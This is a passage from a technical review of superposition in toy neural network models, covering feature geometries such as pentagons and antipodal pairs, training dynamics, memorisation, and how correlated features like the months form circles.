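The triangle and the tetrahedron meet this bound too, at 1/2 and 1/3. The pentagon doesn't, because its worst overlap is 0.81 in absolute value and the bound is 0.61.

Neither bound predicts which shape a model will form. Sixty features in 30 dimensions could in principle be arranged so that no overlap is much larger than the Welch bound of 0.13. Antipodal pairs have overlaps of −1, the largest possible in size, yet the trained models formed them instead over a wide range of sparsity. Both bounds count negative overlaps in full, but the ReLU removes the false readings they cause.

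The total also doesn't determine the shape, because different arrangements can reach the same minimum. Two triangles in the same plane have a total squared overlap of 12, the lowest possible for six features, whatever the angle between them. If the triangles coincide, the features form three pairs, and the model can't distinguish the two features in each pair. If one triangle is turned by 60 degrees, the features form a regular hexagon.

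### Pentagon or hexagon?

In two dimensions, the regular polygons differ in how much positive overlap their features have. Neighbouring features are 120 degrees apart in a triangle and 90 degrees apart in a square, so neither shape has any positive overlap. In a pentagon each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with a cosine of 0.31, and in a hexagon it has two at 60 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5.

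The pentagon needs a negative bias because the ReLU does not remove positive interference. When one feature is fully active and all directions have length 1, both of its neighbours read 0.31 instead of 0. A bias of about −0.45 removes these false readings completely if the squared length of each direction rises to about 1.45, so that a fully active feature still reads 1. When Elhage and colleagues trained a model on five equal features with p = 0.05, it formed a regular pentagon with a slight negative bias and direction lengths different from 1.

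As the previous section showed, cancelling a positive overlap of c in this way leaves an error of c² times the error from dropping the feature. We can therefore count how many dropped-feature errors each polygon saves when only one feature is active:

| Shape | Features stored | Total squared overlap | Positive overlap with each neighbour | Errors saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 1.5 | none | 3 |
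| Square | 4 | 4 | none | 4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 7.5 | 0.31 | 4.52 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 12 | 0.50 | 4.50 |

The pentagon is only slightly better than the other shapes. *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, by Shreyans Jain, reports a similar calculation, based on a notebook by Tom Henighan, in which five features is also the optimum.

The ranking depends on the bias removing false readings completely. A weaker bias lets through small false readings but distorts the true ones less. With the best bias and lengths, the savings rise to about 4.76 for the pentagon and 5.13 for the hexagon, so the hexagon is better when features are rare enough that two are almost never active together. Some of Jain's training runs with six features ended in a hexagon, while others ended in a pentagon with one feature missing.

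Training can settle at several different polygons. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) shows that regular polygons can be critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. A polygon that appears after training is therefore not necessarily the one with the lowest loss.

### When very many features overlap

With thousands of features, individual overlaps can become unimportant. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) studies equal, independent features in the limit of many features, with the ratio of dimensions to features held fixed. Its model has the same ReLU and bias but learns separate matrices for compressing the features and reading them out.

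In one of their trained models, with 512 features and p = 0.045, the matrix that maps inputs to readings had nearly identical diagonal entries (1.29 ± 0.01), and its off-diagonal entries looked like random noise around zero. The biases were also nearly identical (−0.18 ± 0.01). These regularities became stronger as n grew.

If no small set of overlaps dominates, the interference in each reading is a sum of many small contributions, so it approximately follows a normal distribution. The loss then depends on only three numbers: the common diagonal value, the common bias, and the standard deviation σ of the interference relative to the signal. A model can choose the first two freely, but σ has a lower limit:

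σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

The first factor is the variance of a single feature. The second is the minimum total squared overlap from the previous bound, divided by n to get each feature's share. With p = 0.01 and four features per dimension, σ is at least 0.1, while feature values range up to 1.

So the bound that doesn't distinguish between small shapes determines the best loss here. A negative overlap in an antipodal pair is harmless when only one feature is active, but in a large model of this kind, many features are active on every input. Their positive and negative contributions mix, so only the total squared overlap matters.

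To test this account, Cowsik and colleagues built a set of weights by hand. They kept m of the n rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles to each other. Each column, suitably rescaled, then gives the direction of one feature. The resulting table of overlaps has an intricate pattern like a Persian rug, very different from the noise in a trained model. After they tuned the diagonal value and the bias, the hand-built weights had essentially the same loss as trained models.

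Cowsik and colleagues also derive how the loss changes with width. If m/n is much smaller than p, the average loss per feature is about p/3, the same as if the model dropped every feature. If m/n is much larger than p but still small, the loss is of order p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors. Replacing the ReLU with another function that acts on each reading separately would not improve this scaling.

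The theory assumes that the model treats all features alike, so it doesn't apply to every model with many features. The two-dimensional model of Henighan and colleagues, for example, stored five of its 10,000 features and largely ignored the rest. In the smaller models of Cowsik and colleagues, the overlaps were nearly uniform only when features were common. When features were rare, a few large overlaps could dominate, as they do in pairs and pentagons.

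The hand-built weights also show that the sum of the features' dimensionalities reveals little about their shape. The weights form a tight frame, so the sum is m, just as it is for antipodal pairs. The eigenvalues of F don't distinguish the two cases either. Thirty antipodal pairs of unit length in 30 dimensions all have the eigenvalue 2, so the method of Ivanov and colleagues would put all 60 features in one group. They prove that a group with exactly one more feature than dimensions must be a regular simplex (a pair, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent). To identify other shapes, they have to examine the pattern of overlaps within the group.

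### How far the shapes generalise

The shapes are reproducible within the original toy model. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI say they replicated the plot of feature dimensionalities with little trouble. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reports replicating the plot of dimensions per feature.

In a later comment, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original paper, say the shapes are often cleaner when more features must fit in the same space, especially at high sparsity. Longer training also seems to help. They describe their investigation as brief and say it would need more work.

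Elhage and colleagues doubted that the geometry would carry over to other networks. They wrote that the structure seems "too elegant to be true" in some ways, and that there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to their toy model. They expected superposition itself to occur in real networks, but were much less certain about the geometry.

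## How do the shapes arise during training?

Training does not always reach the arrangement with the lowest loss. Gradient descent starts from random weights and keeps changing them in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest, so it can stop at an arrangement that no small change would improve, even if a better one exists. With six very rare features in two dimensions, for example, some runs end in a pentagon even though a hexagon has a lower loss. Shi and colleagues point out that phase diagrams made from trained models therefore show the solutions that training reached, which may not be the best ones.

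### Jumps between dimensionalities

Elhage and colleagues followed the features of one model through training. The model had many equally important and equally rare features, which all ended up in antipodal pairs. Before settling into pairs, some features jumped from one dimensionality to another, and some swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, very little at the first jump and more at the second.

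When features share dimensions, their dimensionalities have to jump together. For example, if a dropped feature joins a triangle and the four features settle into two antipodal pairs in the same plane, the dimensionalities of the triangle's three features fall from 2/3 to 1/2, while that of the added feature rises from 0 to 1/2.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these. But they show the jumps in only one model, and a loss curve can be smooth for other reasons. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 1,024 features fixed random directions in a smaller space and trained only the processing between compression and readout. The network learned all the features in parallel, and for much of training the loss fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the training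 time. Because the directions were fixed, this experiment can't show whether jumps between shapes add up to a smooth curve when the directions are trained too.

Stepwise learning also occurs in networks without superposition. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) gives a theory of two-layer networks that start from very small weights. In this theory, the loss stays on a plateau until the network learns a new feature, then drops. The theory predicts the order, timing and size of the drops. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved this movement between plateaus only for certain settings, such as linear networks. They still lack a proof that covers all of training, especially for deeper networks.

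For the toy model itself, Ivanov and colleagues describe training through the Gram matrix M = W^T W. If the steps are very small, M changes at the rate

dM/dt = −(MΦ + ΦM)

where Φ is a symmetric matrix built from the slope of the loss with respect to the entries of M. If MΦ = ΦM, the eigenspaces of M stop turning, so features stop moving from one group to another. Ivanov and colleagues show that symmetric tight frames, such as triangles and regular polygons, meet this condition when all features are equally sparse.

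This explains how a shape can persist, but not why training arrives at it. The eigenvalues can still change, and the condition doesn't guarantee that a slightly disturbed shape will return. Pentagons and hexagons both satisfy the condition, so it doesn't determine which one a run will reach. Ivanov and colleagues don't solve the full equations, and they note that finding explicit solutions to similar systems in physics is an open problem.

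### From a linear solution to an octahedron

When a model has three hidden dimensions, we can watch its feature directions move during training. Elhage and colleagues trained such a model on six features in two sets of three, where the features in a set are always active together but take independent values. Training went through distinct stages, visible in the loss curve, and each stage changed the shape formed by the directions in a simple way.

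The network first learned roughly what a linear network would learn, which is the principal components of the data, the directions along which the inputs vary most. When the sets are rarely active, the sum of the three features in a set has ten times the variance of any direction that captures only differences between them. A linear network therefore learns to detect that a set is active before it learns to tell its members apart.

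The directions then split as the network moved to a better, nonlinear solution. In some runs, the model went straight to an antiprism (here, two parallel triangles with one turned relative to the other), while in others it arranged the features into antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues presume that the route depends on which shape the model is closest to when the preceding stage ends.

The final shape was an octahedron, which seemed to be a strong attractor. Each of its three antipodal pairs contained one feature from each set. The three features in each set were therefore at right angles to each other, so features that were active together didn't interfere.

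### Why two dimensions are hard

Models with two hidden dimensions are the easiest to draw, but Elhage and colleagues found them much harder to train by gradient descent than models with three. To get clean pentagons, they fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss.

One likely reason is that feature directions in a plane can't easily move past each other. If a feature starts on the wrong side of a neighbour, it has to rotate through the neighbour's direction or shrink towards zero, and both can raise the loss. In three dimensions, it can avoid both by rotating around the neighbour.

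The published pentagons are therefore the best of several attempts and don't show how often a single run finds one. Elhage and colleagues also plotted the losses of the failed attempts as one feature's sparsity changed, and the points formed a separate curve for each shape. This let them see the curves of two shapes cross where the best arrangement changed.

Henighan and colleagues had similar trouble in two dimensions. They used 50,000 updates, each computed on the whole dataset, with a learning rate that fell gradually to zero. In some experiments they also trained from several random starts and kept the run with the lowest training loss. The results depended much less on these choices when the model had more than three hidden dimensions.

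### Polygons as critical points

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, by Chen, Lau, Mendel, Wei and Murfet, is the fullest account of the two-dimensional case. They take the limit of extreme sparsity, where exactly one feature is active on each input, which gives an exact formula for the expected loss. They prove that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of this loss if there are at least as many features as corners. The loss is almost flat near these points, so training slows down and the loss curve plateaus.

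Most of their experiments use six features. If the network stores fewer than six, the others can end up in one of two states. Some always read 0, because a negative bias keeps them below the ReLU's threshold. Others have a direction of length zero and a small positive bias of 1/12, which is the feature's average value, so the network always outputs that average. The formula gives these losses:

| Arrangement | Features stored | Features that always read 0 | Features that read their average | Loss |
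|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one inactive corner | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.153 |
| Square | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.104 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.069 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 |

Chen, Lau and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of examples. The longest sequence they report follows the first four rows in order. Other runs moved between squares with different numbers of inactive corners. Each transition lowered the loss, and none reached the hexagon.

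In every reported transition up to the first pentagon, the number of stored features rises by one and the number that read their average falls by one. This suggests that each newly stored feature previously read its average. A feature that reads its average is above the ReLU's threshold, so its errors can still change its weights. A feature that always reads 0 is below the threshold, where the ReLU is flat, so its errors change its weights little or not at all. Such a feature can sometimes recover, as in the last transition, where one goes from reading 0 to reading its average.

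Chen, Lau and colleagues started one set of these runs near a square, with a little random noise, because this made transitions easier to observe. Even so, only about a quarter of 30 random seeds produced one. In another set, they started 400 runs from weights sampled by the Bayesian method described below. These runs also spent most of their time on plateaus at the predicted losses. Neither set shows how often training from ordinary random weights follows the same path.

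### Measuring the complexity of a polygon

Chen, Lau and colleagues also used the local learning coefficient λ to measure how complex each arrangement is. This coefficient is lower when the weights have more freedom to change without affecting the loss. In the simplest cases, it is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights affects the loss.

With six features in two dimensions, the network has 12 weights and six biases, or 18 parameters. Rotating a pentagon doesn't change the loss, so one direction is free. If the network always outputs 0 for the sixth feature, that feature's two weights and bias can also vary slightly without changing the loss. That leaves 14 directions that matter, and λ is half that number, 7. A hexagon's only free direction is rotation, so 17 directions matter and λ is 8.5. λ is also 8.5 for a pentagon where the network outputs the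 sixth feature's average, because that feature's weights and bias must have exact values.

This measure matters most in Bayesian learning, which doesn't follow a path through the weights. It gives every possible setting of the weights a probability, based on how well the setting fits N training examples and on an initial preference for small weights. The region around a polygon has a high total probability if

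N × L + λ log N + c

is low, where L is the polygon's loss and c is roughly constant. With few examples, a simple arrangement can win despite its higher loss. As N grows, the first term grows faster than the second, so a low loss matters more.

The calculation predicts that the hexagon replaces the pentagon at about 600 examples. When Chen, Lau and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, they found the change between 600 and 700. The agreement is good, although the formula is strictly valid only for large N.

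Like Bayesian learning, SGD generally moved towards lower loss and higher estimated complexity, but it never went from the pentagon to the hexagon. Bayesian learning compares the two regions wherever they are, while SGD has to travel between them, and a barrier of higher loss may block its path. Alternatively, the transition may be possible but rare.

Chen, Lau and colleagues therefore propose that each transition during training has a Bayesian counterpart, but that a Bayesian transition need not occur in training. Their calculations support this for most of the transitions they saw, but are inconclusive for two transitions between squares. The Bayesian counterparts of those two would occur at small N, where the formula is least reliable.

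### Starting weights and optimisers

A hexagon can still form if training starts from the right initial weights. In *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, a 2025 blog study, Shreyans Jain investigated why some runs with six features form a hexagon and others stop at a pentagon.

In the pentagon run that Jain examined, one feature had a high loss throughout but received only small updates. Jain concludes that it was stuck at a saddle point, a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Work by Chen, Lau and colleagues suggests that the feature may instead have been in a flat region where it always read 0. Small updates alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

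Jain then replaced only the missing feature's starting weights with that feature's starting weights from a run that formed a hexagon. The modified model also formed a hexagon. This is good evidence that the starting weights decided the outcome in that case, but Jain reports only one such swap.

The result also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight updates. Jain compared plain SGD with RMSProp, Adam and AdamW, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. SGD left features unlearned and produced no superposition at any setting Jain tried. The other three produced pentagons or hexagons depending on the random start, and different optimisers could produce different shapes from the same start.

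Chen, Lau and colleagues obtained pentagons with SGD, but most of their runs started with at least part of the shape already in place, so their pentagons need not conflict with Jain's SGD result. Jain's study covers a single small setup, so it doesn't show that SGD can never produce superposition from random weights.

Starting weights can cause features to share a neuron even when a model has at least as many hidden dimensions as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which several features can start closest to the same neuron by chance, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there.

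### Data points stored as polygons

Elhage and colleagues trained their model on fresh random inputs throughout, while Henighan and colleagues used a fixed dataset of T examples. Each of Henighan and colleagues' 10,000 features had an activation probability of 0.001, so about ten were active in each example. They rescaled every example to length 1.

With two hidden dimensions and few training examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly. But when Henighan and colleagues plotted the hidden vector h for each of the T training examples, the vectors formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network represented each example as if it were a single feature. Applying the dimensionality formula to these hidden vectors instead of the feature directions gives each example a dimensionality of 2/T.

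This works because two random examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so they are nearly always at right angles in the input space, as two separate features would be. Storing a few dozen examples is then much easier than storing 10,000 features.

A polygon of examples can also have many more corners than a polygon of features. A negative bias that cancels false readings distorts features that vary in strength, but a memorised example always appears at the same strength, so longer hidden vectors can compensate for the bias exactly. For T examples, the vectors need a squared length of 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)), which is about 1.4 for five examples and 46 for 30. Henighan and colleagues note that the model could memorise any number of examples this way if the examples were exactly at right angles to each other and the computer had unlimited precision.

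With about 5,000 examples or more, the network instead formed the pentagon of real features described earlier. At dataset sizes in between, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear shape.

The loss on new data also rose in this middle range before falling again. This pattern, in which more data makes a model worse before making it better, is a form of double descent. To check that it wasn't due to one unlucky dataset, Henighan and colleagues averaged over four models with different random datasets at each size. They also saw the pattern in models with more than two hidden dimensions. It depended on the length of training and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and was strongest when weight decay was low.

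Two researchers replicated the main findings in comments published with the paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but the pentagon appeared only at about 20,000 examples, and the loss on new data reached 5,000 in the middle range, compared with about 1 in the original. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn found double descent with a tenth as many features, with other loss functions, and with a ReLU added between the layers.

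Jermyn also tested what determines when the network switches from memorisation to real features, and found that it depended on how often features were active. Across models with very different sparsities, the switch came when each feature had appeared about ten times in the dataset, although the pattern was less clean with more hidden dimensions. Changing the weight decay didn't move the switch, which is evidence against the idea that it happens because weight decay eventually prevents the long vectors that memorisation requires.

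A network can also store examples and features together. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network gave that example its own direction alongside four features, in place of a fifth feature.

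## What changes when features are correlated or unequal?

The regular shapes in the previous sections come from features that are equally frequent, equally important and mostly independent. Features of real data are rarely like this. If one feature is more or less frequent than the rest, the shape distorts, and a large enough difference can break it. Correlations matter more because they determine which overlaps increase the error, and they can make some overlaps reduce it.

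### One odd feature among five

Elhage and colleagues started from the regular pentagon that five equal features form in two dimensions at p = 0.05, then varied the activation probability of one feature. The other features' directions move away from that feature when it is more frequent than they are, and towards it when it is rarer. The pentagon deforms smoothly until that feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others. The best arrangement then changes abruptly to two antipodal pairs, and the network stops representing that feature.

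A rough calculation shows where the loss curves of the two shapes cross. Suppose the odd feature is r times as frequent as each of the others, and count only inputs with one active feature. In a regular pentagon whose biases cancel all false readings, each feature adds about 0.095 times as much loss as dropping it would. The pentagon's total loss is therefore 0.095 × (4 + r), where 1 is the loss from dropping an ordinary feature. Two antipodal pairs represent four features perfectly and drop the fifth, for a total loss of r. The losses are equal at r = 0.42, when each of the other features is 2.4 times as frequent as the odd one. The calculation ignores the pentagon's deformation and all inputs with two active features, so the close agreement is partly luck.

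### Features that always or never occur together

To study correlation, Elhage and colleagues grouped features into sets. In a correlated set, the features are always active together but take independent values, as in the octahedron experiment in the previous section. The researchers compare this to an image classifier in which fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time. All features in the set are zero with probability S, and otherwise one randomly chosen feature gets a value between 0 and 1.

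Two features from an anticorrelated set can share a dimension as an antipodal pair without any error, however frequent they are, because they are never active together. This arrangement would cause errors every time for two features from a correlated set, since they are always active together.

The trained models fit this explanation. With four features in two dimensions, grouped into two anticorrelated pairs, the features of each pair point in opposite directions. If the pairs are correlated instead, the features of each pair are at right angles. The octahedron has the same structure.

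With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, there is too little room to make the features in each pair orthogonal, so the six features form a hexagon with the two features of each pair side by side. Elhage and colleagues conclude that correlated features are orthogonal if possible, close together if not, and merged into one direction if there is even less room.

Larger models also make correlated features nearly orthogonal. In a model with ten hidden dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, each set forms its own nearly orthogonal basis, and the overlaps are between the sets. Elhage and colleagues raise the possibility that real networks do the same. Researchers could then study inputs from a narrow domain as if there were no superposition, because the features active on those inputs would barely overlap.

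Correlations also make the geometry more reproducible. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers that had to represent seven classes in two dimensions. They compared the angles between class directions across 45 pairs of random seeds. With independent inputs, the arrangement varied widely between seeds. When they coupled classes in pairs, the paired classes became orthogonal, but the other angles still varied. When they arranged the classes in a cycle, so that neighbouring classes were often active together, the arrangement was nearly identical in every run.

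### When correlated features merge

If a network has room for only one of two correlated features, a and b, it can store their sum and ignore their difference. Principal component analysis (PCA) would do the same, since it keeps only the leading principal components.

Suppose two features are always active together, with probability p, and their values a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the network drops one feature and outputs 0 for it, the expected squared error is p/3. An antipodal pair does no better, because its two features are always active together. If the network merges the features and outputs the average of a and b for both, the error falls to p/12.

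Elhage and colleagues varied the activation probability of three such pairs in two dimensions, and found that the hexagon gradually turns into a PCA solution:

| Activation probability | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.05 | Hexagon, no pairs merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Closest to PCA |

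The hexagon works well for rare pairs because the overlap within each pair is useful. Suppose each direction has a squared length of 2/3 and there is no bias. When both features of a pair are fully active, each reading gets 2/3 from its own feature and 1/3 from its partner, for a total of 1. The readings of the other four features are zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs zero for all of them.

Errors appear when the two values in a pair differ. If only one pair is active, the hexagon's expected squared error is 1/18, compared with 1/12 if the network merges each pair and places the three merged directions 120 degrees apart. But when two pairs are fully active, the hexagon's error is 2 and the merged arrangement's is 1. The hexagon is therefore better when pairs are rarely active, and merging becomes better as different pairs are active together more often.

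### A two-feature example

Features in real data usually occur together only some of the time. If two on/off features are each active with probability p, and t is the probability that one is active given that the other is, then t equals p when the features are independent. A network with two hidden dimensions could store the features at right angles without error. A network with one hidden dimension and no bias has three obvious options.

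If the model drops one feature, the expected squared error is p. If it stores the features as an antipodal pair, it misses both whenever they are active together, so the expected error is 2tp. If it points both features the same way, with a squared length of 1/2 each, both readings are (x_1 + x_2)/2. These are correct when both features are active, but when only one is active, both equal 1/2 and the squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Exactly one feature is active with probability 2p(1 − t), so the expected error is p(1 − t).

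| t | Drop one | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p | 0 | p |
| 0.2 | p | 0.4p | 0.8p |
| 1/3 | p | 0.67p | 0.67p |
| 0.6 | p | 1.2p | 0.4p |
| 1 | p | 2p | 0 |

Positive overlap has the lowest error of the three once t exceeds 1/3. Even rare features can easily exceed this threshold. For example, two words might each appear in one document in a thousand, but usually in the same documents. If the words were independent, t would be 0.001 and opposite directions would be far better.

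### Constructive interference

This kind of overlap is central to Prieto and colleagues' account of superposition. They call interference constructive when it brings a reading closer to its correct value. When both features in the example are active and point the same way, each contributes half of its own reading and half of the other's.

They also distinguish two kinds of superposition by the decoder the features require. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover its value to within the chosen tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. Two rare, independent features in an antipodal pair are in non-linear superposition at any strict tolerance, because a linear decoder explains only half of their variance. Two features that are always equal can share a direction in linear superposition, because a linear decoder recovers both perfectly.

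The general argument starts from the linear version of the toy model. Its best solution projects the data onto their top m principal components. If we measure each feature as a deviation from its average, its reading is again its own signal, ||W_i||² x_i, plus interference. If ε_i is the remaining error, x_i − x'_i, then

interference = (1 − ||W_i||²) x_i − ε_i

If the data vary along only m directions, the projection loses nothing and ε_i is zero. Interference from the other features then supplies exactly the part of the reading that the feature's own signal lacks. The squared lengths of the directions in such a projection add up to m, so a feature's own signal supplies m/n of its reading on average. For twelve features spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, each feature's own signal supplies one sixth of its reading, and the other features supply five sixths.

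For rare, independent features, the loss acts like a repulsion between directions, so the best arrangement spreads them out. When correlated features support each other's readings, spreading them out would remove useful evidence, so the best arrangement places features that tend to co-occur close together.

Real data vary along many directions, so a projection onto m of them leaves some error. Some of this error appears as false readings of absent features, which a ReLU and a negative bias can still suppress. Projection and suppression can therefore work together in one network. Prieto and colleagues don't give a full mathematical account of when each dominates.

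Ivanov and colleagues draw a related distinction between incidental and structural interference. Incidental interference comes from compression. For example, a network can reuse the same dimensions for marine biology and abstract algebra because the two rarely come up together. Structural interference reflects a relationship between the features, such as the order of the days of the week. In their view, incidental interference is worth undoing, but structural interference carries information about how concepts relate.

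### Narrow layers and weight decay

Prieto and colleagues first tested their account by training linear and ReLU networks of different widths on twelve synthetic on/off features, arranged in a cycle like the months so that neighbours are often active together. The linear network always learned the leading principal components, which reflect the cycle. The ReLU network did the same at widths below six, but from six to ten dimensions it arranged the features in antipodal pairs. At twelve dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own, the features became orthogonal and the circular arrangement disappeared.

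The switch happens at six dimensions, the smallest number that can hold all twelve features in antipodal pairs. With fewer dimensions, some of the twelve directions must overlap positively, and it helps if those directions belong to features that occur together. With six or more, the network can avoid positive overlap entirely. Features on opposite sides of the cycle are also good candidates for antipodal pairs because they are seldom active together.

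Weight decay also favours constructive interference. A network that relies on the ReLU to filter out interference needs feature directions with a length of about 1, so its total squared weight is roughly the number of features it stores. A projection onto m principal components has a total squared weight of m. With 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the projection's total is 200, while the ReLU network's can reach 10,000. The lower total is worthwhile only if the data are correlated enough for the projection to reconstruct them well.

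### Ten thousand words

Prieto and colleagues used text to study more realistic correlations. Their Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS) setting takes the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common words such as prepositions. Each word is one feature. An input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word appears anywhere in them and 0 otherwise. The ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues then compresses and reconstructs these inputs. They used about 1.6 million inputs for training and 180,000 for validation.

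With 200 hidden dimensions, the directions of related words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. A cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. This is what they expected if narrow layers and weight decay both favour constructive interference.

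The evidence for the clusters comes mainly from two-dimensional maps of the word directions, and such maps can distort distances. Two other mapping methods also showed clusters, so the clusters don't depend on one algorithm. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, formed meaningful groups, probably because the network had learned the topics they share but not how to tell the individual words apart.

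The word "Beatles" shows more directly how context helps. The network hardly reconstructs it when it is the only word in the input, but reaches an R² above 0.5 for it on real text. In 81% of the validation examples that contain the word, the network's output for "Beatles" is closer to 1 than it would be for the word alone. Related words, such as the band members' surnames, raise this output. When the related words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress a false positive.

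This makes the network likely to miss such a word in an unusual context. "Christmas" is a milder case. It gives a reading of about 0.2 on its own, and words such as "December" raise that towards 1.

Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words were in each kind of superposition in a model with 800 dimensions. With an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The network presumably reconstructed most of the remaining 5,405 too poorly to count as either.

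The ReLU is therefore still necessary for most of the words this model recovers. Those words can also benefit from constructive interference, since "Beatles" depends on both its context and the ReLU. The count measures whether a linear decoder is sufficient, not how much the overlaps help.

When Prieto and colleagues combined more lines of text into each input, more words were active at once, but fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output. The extra active words would mostly add interference if features were independent, but here they also add evidence about the topic.

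### The circle of months

The names of the months form a circle in several language models. In WikiText, January appears more often with December and February than with August. When Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the features for the twelve months in the data, the first two components arranged them in a circle in calendar order. The directions for the months in the trained BOWS network, a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions, formed the same circle.

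A linear decoder recovered the months from this network with an R² of 0.98, and no two months were orthogonal, so the months are in linear superposition. But the circle can't be the whole representation. Two dimensions could be enough to recover twelve words this well if the data were almost two-dimensional, but the month directions also vary along a third component, which gives the circle a wave.

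Seasonal words lie near the months they occur with, so "December" raises the reading of "Christmas". If a text mentions all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel and don't cause a false reading, because the months lie on a circle and those on the far side from "Christmas" contribute negatively.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why the shape is a circle. It studies word embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Its key assumption is that, after adjusting for each word's overall frequency, how often the names of two months occur together depends only on the number of months between them.

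The table of these adjusted frequencies then has the same pattern in every row, shifted by one place each time. The eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. If nearby months occur together more often than distant ones, the waves with the largest eigenvalues are the slow ones, which complete one cycle per year. The first two coordinates of month k are therefore proportional to

(cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12))

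This is a circle with the months 30 degrees apart. The next pair of coordinates goes around twice a year, which explains waves like the one in the third component.

Real text only approximately meets the assumption. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tested it on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average for each gap between months predicted the values for individual pairs with an R² of 0.87. The months' predicted positions in the first four components had an average cosine of 0.96 with their measured positions, compared with 0.35 with shuffled labels.

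The circle doesn't depend only on how often months occur with each other. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month–month entries from the co-occurrence table for English Wikipedia, which had a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months, excluding May because it has other meanings, still formed a circle in the correct order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal and carry the same information about the time of year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

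Word embedding models have no ReLU to filter interference, so these results show that correlations alone can produce the circle. They also suggest that the circle's shape depends on many related words.

### Circles without correlations

However, a circle doesn't prove that there is constructive interference. Networks trained on modular addition, where the count returns to zero after a fixed maximum, also arrange the numbers in circles, even though no two numbers occur together more often than any others. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing presence-coding features, such as whether a word appears, from value-coding features, such as an angle or a map coordinate. If a network needs the sine and cosine of an angle for a calculation, plotting those two values against each other will produce a circle.

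Prieto and colleagues tested this on a network that learned the compass direction from one US city to another, for the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there were no correlations to exploit. The network's representations still contained a map, since a linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions in its representations that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

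One suggested way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether features that lie close together are also active together. Features for neighbouring months are active together, but those for the cities are not, and the cities' arrangement reflects values that the network uses in its calculation.

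## Can overlap be removed from a whole layer, and at what price?

To avoid overlap, a layer with n features and m dimensions has to drop at least n − m features, which greatly increases the error when features are rare. If each feature is active with probability p, an antipodal pair of equally important features has an expected squared error of p²/3, compared with p/3 if the model drops one of them. At p = 0.05, removing the overlap therefore makes the error 20 times larger.

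Two less demanding options are to isolate only a few features or to give the layer more dimensions. Researchers have also tried several changes to training that discourage overlap across a whole layer. Many of these experiments measure whether each neuron responds to a single feature, which is a different property from orthogonality. For example, two orthogonal features rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes are not aligned with neurons, while an antipodal pair on one neuron's axis is aligned but overlaps as much as possible.

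### The price of isolating k features

Suppose all n features keep directions of length 1, and k of them must be at right angles to every other feature. These k features take up k dimensions, so the other n − k features have to fit into the remaining m − k. The lower bound on total squared overlap from the first section, n(n − m)/m, applies to these other features if we replace n with n − k and m with m − k:

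Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)² ≥ (n − k)(n − m)/(m − k)

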